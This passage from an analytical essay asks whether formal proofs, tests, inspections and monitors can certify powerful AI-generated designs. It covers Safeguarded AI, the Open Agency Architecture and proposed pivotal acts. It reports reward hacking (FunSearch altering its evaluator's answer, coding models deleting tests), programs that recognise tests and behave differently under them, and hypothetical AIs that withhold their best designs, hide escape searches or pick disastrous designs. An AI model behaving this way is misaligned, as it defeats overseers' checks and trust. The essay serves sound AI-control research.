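Ammann applies this to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would pair each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus into a cell. Each model covers only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. A virus with 10 proteins and a human body with around 3,000 surface proteins would require about 30,000 of these local checks. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond present abilities.

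Checking one pair of proteins at a time can miss combinations. HIV enters a cell by attaching to one human protein, changing shape and then attaching to another. Neither human protein is enough on its own, so a check of whether any single pair allows entry could pass HIV. The checker could instead reject every sequence whose proteins attach strongly to any surface protein, which would catch HIV but also reject many more harmless sequences. The claim also covers only entry into human cells, so a virus that killed wheat would pass.

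Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, doubts that anyone can build models that are both certain to contain the truth and precise enough to prove anything useful. Nobody has settled this, and the answer probably differs between subjects. Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids, but not chatbots. She also expects AI to help people write the models in a form people can still read.

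AI models that learn the world from data may also capture correlations without capturing causes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that such a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions. An engineer also needs to know how the risk would change if visibility became worse, which a correlation alone cannot establish. A world-altering design is a deliberate change to the world, so its operators would need to know what effects that change would have.

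Ammann also limits her claims to the use of AI systems that are dangerous to interact with directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI whose plan depends on regularities people do not know. The two may therefore disagree less about what proofs can do than about whether the weaker AI would be enough.

### Testing and inspecting the finished object

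Physical tests can reveal gaps that nobody thought to look for. An engineer could put a temporary load of 14M/L² on the beam before anyone walks under it. The beam with weak steel would hold, but the one with missing welds would collapse.

Tests alone cannot establish very small probabilities of failure. If a device fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below a small bound b, an engineer needs about 3/b trials without a failure. A bound of one in a hundred requires about 300 trials, and a bound of one in a billion requires about three billion. Tests are more useful for checking a model's parameters, because a proof can then combine many measured parts into a claim about the whole.

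Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the specification as well. Their tool damages a program, for example by deleting a statement, and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something, as IronFleet's was. Engineers could do the same with a physical design by removing a safety valve from the drawings and checking whether the certificate still passes.

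Inspection checks whether the built object matches the design. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, but these depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Tampering can be hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how to sabotage a chip's random number generator by changing only the impurities in some of its transistors. The wires keep their shapes, so an ordinary microscope image still matches the design.

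The owner of an object may also refuse to let anyone look inside. Inspectors face this problem with nuclear warheads, whose designs are secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version. The inspector has one warhead she trusts, perhaps because she picked it at random from a deployed missile, and wants to know whether another matches it.

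1. The owner secretly preloads two identical sets of neutron detectors. If a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to a certain detector, he gives that detector a starting count of 7,000.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which warhead.
3. They send neutrons through both warheads and read the final counts.

Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends with a count of about 10,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design. The count varies randomly by about 100. If part of a fake lets through 3,600 neutrons instead of 3,000, the detector there reads about 10,600, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The owner could preload one set of detectors to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector would put that set behind the genuine warhead and see the mismatch. The chance of cheating this way for ten rounds without being caught is about one in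 a thousand.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. Ben Fisch, Daniel Freund and Moni Naor have developed similar protocols for other physical properties, such as whether two DNA samples match.

This method could help a company or government prove that its machine matches a certified one without revealing how the machine works. But the inspector still needs a trustworthy original for comparison. The method detects only differences that affect neutrons, so a fake with different software would pass.

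### Run-time monitors

Tests and inspections happen before use, but the environment can change afterwards. A run-time monitor keeps comparing the real system with the model during operation. If the two differ, it switches to a fallback, such as stopping the machine. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems too strong, since the guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them.

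Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex constructs a monitor from the model used in the proof. At each step, the monitor checks whether the model allows the change from the previous measured state to the current one. If it does, the proof's conclusion still applies to the real system, as far as the measurements are accurate. ModelPlex also proves that the monitor's test is correct, so the monitor adds little to the trusted base.

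A driverless car travelling at 20 metres per second can see 40 metres ahead. The model assumes that the brakes reduce its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car can then stop in 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, so it is safe. While it brakes, the monitor checks that its speed falls by at least 0.6 metres per second in each tenth of a second. On ice, the speed falls by only 0.1 metres per second in that time. The monitor detects the shortfall at once, but the car now needs 200 metres to stop.

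The monitor has to detect the problem while the fallback still works. If the car had touched its brakes briefly on the empty road, it could have discovered the ice and slowed to just under 9 metres per second, from which it can stop in 40 metres on ice. Zou makes the related point that a vehicle has to notice that its assumptions have failed and also work out what this means for safe operation.

Ammann describes a design that builds this requirement into the checks. A complicated controller runs the system, and a simple backup controller can bring it to safety from certain states, called recoverable. Before each step, a checker tests whether the system will still be recoverable afterwards. If it won't be, the backup takes over immediately. The invariant is that the backup can always bring the system to safety. The checker never has to predict more than a few steps ahead, and it does not need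 information about how the complicated controller works.

An irreversible act breaks this invariant at the first step. Once someone has released mosquitoes carrying a gene drive that can spread indefinitely, a monitor might detect the drive in a neighbouring country within a few generations, but nobody can recall the mosquitoes. Biologists could release a second drive to counteract the first, but that design would have its own gap. The reactions in a nuclear explosion end in about a millionth of a second, so nobody could act in time even with a perfect monitor.

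Some acts are only partly irreversible. Two years after Farman and his colleagues reported the loss of Antarctic ozone, governments agreed to limit the production of CFCs, and they later banned it almost completely. That fallback kept the damage from getting much worse, but it could not remove the CFCs already in the air. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s, some eighty years after the loss was reported.

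## When an AI writes both the design and the certificate

An engineer who uses the wrong strength for steel is about as likely to underrate a beam as to overrate it. When an AI searches many designs for one that passes, the errors no longer balance out, because the designs a model overrates are the most likely to pass.

Soundness still protects the operators from false certificates, however clever or hostile the AI is. Making many attempts hardly helps the AI. If a false claim passes a probabilistic check with probability at most 2^−100, an AI that submits a million proofs of it, each checked with fresh randomness, has less than a one in 10^24 chance of getting any of them accepted.

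This protection assumes that the AI cannot interfere with the checker. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. One concerns FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists similar behaviour in models trained to write code, such as overwriting tests and deleting checks. The operators should therefore run the checker on a separate computer that never runs anything the AI supplies.

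Even then, soundness protects only the stated claim, which is about a model.

### Choosing the best of a million designs

Suppose a computer model predicts how many tonnes a bridge can carry. Each prediction is the true figure plus an error, and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 5 tonnes. For a bridge picked at random, the model has about a 2 percent chance of overstating the true figure by more than 10 tonnes.

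Now suppose an AI generates N designs and submits the one with the highest prediction. In the worst case, every design really carries 100 tonnes, so the ranking depends only on the errors, and the winner is the design with the largest one. This error is roughly σ√(2 ln N). The exact average for a bell curve is slightly lower:

| Designs searched | σ√(2 ln N) | Winner's average error | Winner's average prediction |
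|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ | 116 tonnes |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3σ | 4.9σ | 124 tonnes |

A certificate could correctly prove that the model predicts a capacity of 124 tonnes for the winning bridge, even though the bridge would collapse under 101 tonnes.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a short proof that the winner's error averages at most σ√(2 ln N) if big errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The winner's error is one of the N errors, so it cannot exceed the largest, and the largest averages at most that amount. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calls this effect the optimizer's curse and credits it to Smith and Winkler, among others.

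If the designs differ in true strength, part of the winner's lead is real. When true strength varies as much as the errors do, half the lead is error on average, and that error is still about 3.4σ for a million designs. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search or Scoring?* that an error that is the same for every design does not affect the ranking.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect in simulated robots. Their planners use a learned model to predict the results of many possible actions, then choose the action whose predicted result looks most like the goal. On one set of tasks, which included opening a door, this scoring rule ranked a successful action above a failed one 94 percent of the time when applied to real outcomes. When applied to the model's predictions, it did so 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Searching four times as many actions did not improve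 the real outcomes on these tasks. Averaging recorded demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

This effect does not weaken a bound that holds for every design in a class. Suppose a theorem shows that the model's prediction never exceeds the true strength of any bridge of a certain type by more than 8 tonnes. Then the prediction for the chosen bridge is at most 8 tonnes too high, whether the AI searched a thousand designs or a trillion. The safe theorem for beams gives this kind of bound, because it covers every structure that meets its assumptions. A bound that holds for only 99 percent of designs is still vulnerable, because a million designs include about 10,000 exceptions and a search for the highest prediction will tend to pick one of them.

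### Thompson's circuit

The best-known example of a search that went outside a model is an electronic circuit from the 1990s. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes how Thompson evolved it on a chip made of cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible, because each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer.

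Thompson began with 50 random circuits. He loaded each onto the real chip, played it both tones and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. He then made the next 50 from the better circuits, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and watched for any change. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no wired path to the output. One of them sent its result nowhere, yet fixing its value severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

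In the digital model of the chip, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. A checker that used this model could have certified a valid proof that removing those cells would change nothing, even though removing them would have stopped the real circuit from working properly.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked across the temperature range of the experiment, which spanned about 10 degrees Celsius, but it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees or cooled it to 23.5. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

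### Designs that exploit a simulator

Thompson tested his circuits on a real chip, so the effects they used were real, but a search inside a simulator can find designs that work only because the simulator is wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how evolutionary searches amplify minor flaws in simulated physics.

Dharna and colleagues recount later cases. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, AI players learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and their opponents could not use them. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, but these moves would not work in the real game.

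*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes using a language model to design arrangements of solar panels. The model wrote programs that generated the arrangements, and a simulator calculated how much energy each would collect in a day. The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in the air. The researchers had a coding agent add a test that every panel connects to the ground. The next search produced stacks of slivers less than a millimetre wide, which the simulator failed to register as solid, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. After further repairs, the best designs collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel.

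This repair loop works when somebody can recognise a false success. Anyone can see that a solar panel cannot float. But if a design relies on an undiscovered regularity of nature, as Yudkowsky expects of a pivotal act, people may be unable to tell a discovery from a simulator bug. A small experiment could settle the question if the effect also occurs at that scale.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

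The specification can be at fault even if the model is accurate. It may be empty, meaning that every design meets it. For example, "if the pressure is above 5 and below 3, the tank will not burst" is true of any tank, because the pressure can never be both. A verifier can guard against this by requiring the prover to give an example of a situation that satisfies all the assumptions.

Mathematics provides recent examples of statements that are too weak. People have translated many of Paul Erdős's hundreds of open problems into Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, solved Problem 124 by proving a weaker statement than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the AI found a trivial proof. In Problem 480, someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists other errors that make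 a formal statement too easy, such as leaving out part of the problem or covering only non-negative numbers when the original covers all real numbers.

Sometimes the difficulty is in the original wording. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof for Problem 728 settled one version of a vague question, and that it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that version.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind report that only 6.5 percent of 200 graded candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and argues that Lean proofs fix this. Lean would reject the faulty arguments, but it would still accept a correct answer to an unintended version of a problem.

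AI reviewers do not reliably catch such mistakes. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements in a Lean library that survived several rounds of review by the AI that worked on it. The AI repeatedly failed to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

A specification can also be correct but narrower than its readers suppose. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable, as its designers had asked, but it used coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again. Nobody had thought to forbid it because the physicists had always avoided it themselves.

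This kind of gap is more dangerous if the AI is hostile. Suppose a million designs meet a specification and one of them is a disaster. An AI that picked at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it, while a hostile AI would choose it every time.

### Designs that the AI withholds

Soundness does not force a prover to supply a good design. If the AI reports that it found nothing safe, the operators usually cannot check this, because "no design meets the specification" is a claim about every possible design. An AI that wanted the operators to fail could keep reporting that it found nothing, or supply a mediocre design and claim that nothing better exists.

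This is less harmful than a false certificate, because the operators lose only the benefit of the design. But that loss could be serious if they needed the design to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

The operators could reward the AI for useful designs that pass, give it nothing for reporting failure, and penalise it for harmful designs they catch. An AI that wanted the reward would then submit a good design if it had one. However, this relies on what the AI wants, and certificates were meant to avoid that reliance.

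The operators could also test what the AI can do by giving it problems they have already solved. Dharna and colleagues recall a 2001 experiment in which Claus Wilke and colleagues bred computer programs that copied themselves. The researchers tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs evolved that recognised the test's inputs and stopped copying during the test. An advanced AI might similarly recognise a test, do well on it, and still withhold its best designs when the operators need them.

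Asking several separately trained AIs helps if at least one is willing to provide a good design. But AIs trained in similar ways might all withhold it.

### What the defences cost

The operators can fix the specification before the AI starts work, as the host does in proof-carrying code. This prevents the AI from choosing a convenient claim, but the claim may still be wrong. AI4SLT recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems in Lean, regularly runs AI systems on its statements, which either solves the problems or exposes faulty wording. The operators of a physical design could similarly ask a second AI for an obviously harmful design that meets the specification. They also have to resist weakening the specification whenever the AI reports failure, or the AI will in effect decide which requirements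 remain. With a fixed specification, they can ask only for what they can state precisely, and must give up designs whose safety depends on anything else.

Restricting designs to a well-understood class makes it easier to prove bounds that cover all of them. Thompson explains that human designers already do this because they cannot solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit. They divide the circuit into parts and limit how the parts interact. He believed that his evolved circuit used much less silicon than a conventional design would, though he conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. The gains from a search may shrink when the rules are strict. In the solar panel example, the best valid arrangement collected only 2.9 percent more energy than an earlier human design with the same panel area. For a pivotal act, the restriction might exclude every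 design powerful enough to work.

An independent model can expose errors that the search selected. Suppose a second bridge model also has a typical error of 5 tonnes, unrelated to the first model's errors, and the AI did not use it in the search. On average, it will predict 100 tonnes for the winner that the first model rated at 124. But if the operators accept any bridge that the second model rates at 110 or more, and let the AI keep submitting bridges that really carry 100, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one of the first hundred will pass, so they have to limit the number of attempts. They will also reject some good designs, since a bridge that really carries 110 tonnes fails half the time. And if both models leave out the same interaction, the second will not reveal the resulting error.

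Thompson proposed a physical version of this check, in which each circuit would have to work on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would fail. A circuit could still pass by using effects that all the chips share, and those effects might change in untested conditions.

The last defence is a safety margin larger than the largest plausible error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin can be fairly small even when the search is huge, because the chance that any of a million errors exceeds 6σ is about one in a thousand. The operators could subtract 6σ, or 30 tonnes, from the winner's predicted 124 and allow a load of 94. The margin wastes more capacity on a bridge whose prediction of 100 tonnes is exactly right, because they would allow only 70.

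Errors from simulator bugs do not follow a bell curve. Suppose one design in 100,000 triggers a bug that doubles its predicted strength. Testing the simulator on 1,000 random designs would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing the bug, but a search of a million designs would include about ten that trigger it and would choose one of them. In the first solar search, the winning design appeared to collect about four times as much energy as a flat panel. Subtracting a 30 percent margin still leaves 2.8 times, which is more than any valid design in the study achieved.

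## Candidate world-altering designs, tested one by one

Operators who accept only designs they can check may exclude every design strong enough to matter. To see whether they would, we can take the acts that people have proposed and ask the same questions about each:

- Can anyone state the needed claim exactly?
- Does anyone know of a certificate for it that a prover could feasibly produce?
- Is the model good enough for the certificate to hold in the real world?
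- Would success end the acute danger, the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys the world?

A single candidate with four clear yeses would refute Yudkowsky's claim that no pivotal output is checkable.

### Proofs of fixed theorems

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build a safe AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that a far smarter mind may think of strategies they have missed, perhaps using the radio waves its circuits give off. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits and suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob says the AI could choose its answer to help a future hostile AI.

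Alice's last version lets the AI output only proofs. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. The AI's proof goes into a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work".

It seems safe because the AI has few choices. A sound verifier can output only 0 if the theorem does not follow from the axioms, so the AI can only choose whether to supply a proof when the theorem does follow. With ten theorems it could send at most 2^10 = 1,024 messages, each a list of statements that follow from the axioms.

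But Bob also calls the system useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how the answer would save the world. He thinks such a box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's own research by only a week or a month, because most of MIRI's work is finding the right theorems to prove. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 fit his view, since they do not prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

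Alice could also let the AI suggest theorems. For example, it might propose a framework for building AIs and prove a theorem about it. Bob objects that the AI could then influence how people design later AIs, and might hide a deadly trick in the framework. Even if the proof is valid, the trick could lie in something the theorem does not mention.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if outputting a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, "I would pivot there!" He was replying, in a published debate, to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more optimistic about aligning powerful AI, partly because he expects AIs to do most of the work at some point. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thinks a fairly shallow system might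 find the proof by memorising a huge number of simple patterns and searching deeply. He is not sure, because mathematicians pursue goals when they prove one result on the way to another, and that skill might carry over to manipulating people.

Without the aliens, somebody has to find a theorem whose proof matters that much. One obvious candidate, "This AI is safe," can't be stated without a definition of safety and a description of what each of the AI's actions would lead to. Anyone who could write these down would already have done much of the work of alignment.

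*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* offers 20 other ideas. One defines an AI as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, with unlimited time to study the world the AI created, would agree that it was aligned. Readers objected that many of the ideas are not formal statements, and the author estimated that only two or three would be practical with systems people are likely to build in time. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break is one of the easier ideas to state formally. A complete proof of its security would probably be very hard to find, since for most kinds of encryption it would also settle the P versus NP problem. Better encryption would also not make dangerous AIs any safer.

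*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a theorem-proving AI to earn at least $100 billion, spending the money on an international organisation that looks for dangerous AI research, and then winning support for a ban. The post puts the combined cost of the American NSA and CIA at $25 billion a year, so $100 billion would fund agencies of that size for four years. The AI could also help the organisation break common encryption and find unknown flaws in software. One reader objected that this was two plans, one to make money and one to save the world with it, and the author agreed. Proofs could help with the first, but the ban depends on governments, and the author admits to having thought much less about that part.

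### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, set out a plan to end the acute danger with the help of certificates. (This is the online name of David Dalrymple, who later led the paper on guaranteed safe AI.) The plan rests on four hypotheses:

- People and AIs can build a model of the world that people understand and that covers enough science to end the acute danger.
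- People can list features of the future, such as particular kinds of harm, so that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely.
- A computer can prove limits on these features for an AI's plan. Other AIs may speed up the search for a proof but cannot make a false one pass.
- Developers can train AIs to stop pursuing their goals after a set time.

If one of these turns out to be false, davidad expects people to discover it before they use the AI, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe.

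The second hypothesis avoids having to specify everything people value. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, compare it to protecting someone's hearing, which can be done by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

The model would contain many probability distributions instead of one, because people often cannot say how likely each scientific theory is. Suppose three theories put the chance that a plan causes harm at 1, 2 and 4 percent. Any weighted average of these is at most 4 percent, so a checker who confirms that limit for each theory has confirmed it for every way of weighting them. But if all three theories leave out the same interaction, the true chance could be 10 percent.

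davidad used to criticise similar proposals on the ground that no model can prove what will happen in reality. He now thinks good enough models are plausible. He expects the modelling to consist mostly of gathering science that people already have, while the AI supplies superhuman engineering. Here he disagrees with Yudkowsky, who expects a pivotal act to exploit regularities that people have not discovered.

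A summary in the discussion of davidad's post applies the plan to the standard test problem of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without otherwise having a large effect on the world. The theorem would state that the AI's policy does this with high probability in every model in the set. The set must be broad enough that, for any trick a hostile AI might try, at least one model exposes it. But if the set is too broad, every useful policy will fail in some model where freak accidents are common. According to the summary, the plan's main hope is to strike this balance, which davidad had not yet demonstrated even in a toy example. The summary also warns that a system able to find such a policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, as an AI's search does on any specification.

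The model would be enormous, and Kolly and Segerie report that people would have to verify it line by line. They add that nobody could simulate even one room molecule by molecule, and they find it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would need to include. davidad believed the project would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie also report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that checks on AIs that act in an environment worked only for simple environments.

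The plan also does not specify what the AI would do to end the danger. Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot among the possibilities. The architecture is a way to check such an act, so it can succeed only if people can write a specification and a good enough model for at least one.

### Verified software and infrastructure

The plan's successor is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed, in 2024, to show that AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers that check its outputs.

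The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency would stop funding a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. davidad, then the programme's director, said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had predicted, so he expected ordinary progress to soon supply most of the abilities he needed. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

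In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, published a new thesis. She wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity. According to the programme's website, rapid progress had also disproved the original plan's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

davidad's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. For a water pump, the claim might be "no command reaches the pump unless it carries a valid signature from the control room". A suitable invariant is that every command waiting to go to the pump has passed the signature check. The proof can be fairly short and cover every message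 an attacker might send. It does not cover an attacker who steals the control room's key, or an employee who connects a laptop on the pump's side of the firewall.

Systems with certificates of this kind have already withstood serious attacks. In HACMS, an American military research programme, attackers tried to break into real systems, including a piloted helicopter, and the formally verified components held up. These included seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann notes that such proofs have required far more work as systems get larger, which she hopes AI will change. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Ammann's programme also has an open call for proposals, which requires each team to state its assumptions and what it expects an attacker to be able to do. A separate team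 then attacks the finished system, which can expose wrong assumptions that the proof checker would never examine.

Better security could block some of the ways an AI might do harm, and Christiano thinks contributions like this can add up to a real reduction in risk. But someone could still train a dangerous AI on their own computers, so verified infrastructure would not end the danger.

A gatekeeper might come closer if nearly everyone used it. Suppose 20 developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe unless they use a perfect gatekeeper. If none of them uses one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88 percent. If 18 do, it falls to 19 percent, which is much lower, but the other two developers still put the world in serious danger.

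### A checked molecular simulator

In an online discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one reader answered the challenge to name a strong but checkable act by proposing a tool for people to design nanomachines, which are machines built from individual molecules. The AI would output only a program that simulates atoms quickly and accurately. Engineers wearing virtual-reality headsets would then assemble the machines themselves in the simulation and watch how the atoms move.

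Their main project would be a scanner that reads preserved human brains in enough detail to run them as software. Copies of alignment researchers could then work much faster than the people outside who were building dangerous AIs. In this proposal people choose where every atom goes, so the AI cannot simply hide a trap in a finished design. It could still try to mislead the designers through the simulator, and the proposal includes several checks against this:

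1. Run the AI's program on small volumes and short times, and compare the results with those of slower code that people trust.
2. Search automatically for arrangements of atoms on which the two programs disagree.
3. Require a proof that the program conserves energy, momentum and electric charge.
4. Require proven limits on the program's errors.
5. Require a proof that every run takes the same time, so that the AI cannot discourage some designs by making them slow to simulate.

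The proposal also relies on the laws of physics being the same everywhere. If the program applies one rule to every small cube of space, and the rule depends only on the neighbouring cubes, then engineers can verify the rule once for all of space. This is much like checking a network one node at a time. However, a fast program probably saves time by treating large regions all at once. Tests on small volumes would miss errors from those shortcuts, so the proven error limits would have to cover them.

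Conservation laws are a weak check by themselves. A chemical bond behaves roughly like a spring, with energy ½mv² + ½kx², where k is its stiffness. A simulated bond conserves this energy whatever k is, so if the AI doubled k, the program would still conserve energy, momentum and charge, but the bond would vibrate about 41 percent too fast. Comparing the program with the trusted code would catch this error, provided the trusted code has the right stiffness.

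Error limits are hard to prove for long simulations. The reader who made the proposal acknowledged that small errors can grow out of control as a simulation gets larger. Atoms in a liquid collide at least a trillion times a second, and collisions magnify errors, so no useful limit on the error in each atom's position could hold for long. The engineers would need limits on averages instead, such as how often a moving part jams. They could also run each design thousands of times, as the proposal suggests, but 3,000 runs without a failure would give 95 percent confidence only that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails. If the scanner used a billion such machines, up to a million might still fail.

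The AI's program could also contain a hidden search for a way to escape from the computer. The search could try something different on every run, since the engineers would keep giving the program new designs. The proposal therefore calls for proofs about everything from the hardware to the programming language, as well as attacks by security researchers. Its author preferred a narrow AI, which would need much less checking. The author also admitted having no clear argument that an AI could be strong enough to write the simulator yet too weak to manipulate its operators.

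Other participants pointed out that a design tool helps only with problems that people could eventually solve themselves. A similar tool might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Even with a perfect simulator, the engineers would have to build the first nanomachines, make the scanner work, run the copied brains, have them solve alignment, and finish before anyone else builds a dangerous AI. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

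### Nanomachines that destroy GPUs

Yudkowsky's own example, burning all GPUs, would end the acute danger more directly. In *AGI Ruin*, he says the nanomachines would have to hunt for GPUs in an "incredibly complicated open environment". He considers this needlessly difficult to align, which is one reason he does not recommend it.

The operators might want to certify that "the machines will destroy every GPU and harm nothing else". Suppose the world has 100 million GPUs and a trillion other chips. If the machines miss one GPU in 1,000, 100,000 survive, and someone who collected them could train a powerful AI. If the machines mistake one in a million of the other chips for a GPU, they destroy a million of those, perhaps including some in hospital equipment. Even if the machines made no mistakes, they would do harm, because people use GPUs for many purposes besides AI. The specification would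 have to list which harms are acceptable.

It would also have to cover time, because factories could soon make new GPUs. The machines would have to keep working for years or destroy the factories as well. Running for years would conflict with davidad's wish for AIs that stop after a set time. If the machines copied themselves to reach every building on Earth, the design would also have the problems of self-spreading designs, where a small error in the copying rate can remove any limit on the total number. Nobody has proposed a certificate for a claim like this.

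People also disagree about whether an AI could design such machines without experiments. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it could not. Its author accepts that the known laws of physics probably cover everything in a nanomachine, but doubts that anyone could simulate a complex one from those laws. A new circuit board often works the first time because engineers have already studied every chip on it. They have no comparable knowledge of the parts of nanomachines, so an AI would need good laboratories and detailed reports of its failures.

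Yudkowsky replied that people had made the same kind of argument about protein folding. In 2008, some told him that even a superintelligence could not predict protein shapes, but AlphaFold 2, an AI far short of superintelligence, later predicted a great many of them. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins chosen because they fold predictably. Another participant answered that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors, especially in long loops, and that small errors would accumulate in an untested design.

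AlphaFold seems to support both sides. It can predict a protein's shape without a new experiment on that protein, but it learned from a large database of shapes that scientists had measured over decades. Nobody has a similar database for nanomachines.

How quickly errors accumulate depends on which parts the AI can use. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each has an independent 99 percent chance of behaving as predicted, the chance that all of them do is about 0.004 percent. If the AI can find parts that are 99.999 percent predictable, that chance rises to about 99 percent. The discussion quotes Eric Drexler, who has written books on nanotechnology, on how engineers manage with incomplete knowledge. They look up the strength of steel in tables of measurements, and they make aircraft wings stronger than their calculations require. The flow of water inside a pipe is turbulent and unpredictable,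 but the tap still delivers water. An AI could use similar methods, although the tables Drexler describes come from experiments.

Even if the AI could design a working nanomachine without experiments, the operators would need evidence that its model is right before they could rely on a certificate. The AI might infer a part's behaviour from scattered data, but people who cannot follow the inference would have to measure the part. These experiments would take time and would themselves have to be safe. They would test the parts, but would not give the operators a model of everything the machines might encounter outside the laboratory.

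### Plans that depend on how people react

Plans that rely on persuasion, treaties or law enforcement may need no new physics, but they need a model of how people will behave. *AGI Ruin* uses human minds as an example of a domain that people understand poorly, and warns that someone who saw a superintelligence's strategy for influencing them might still not understand why it worked. The AI might also influence the operators who check such a plan.

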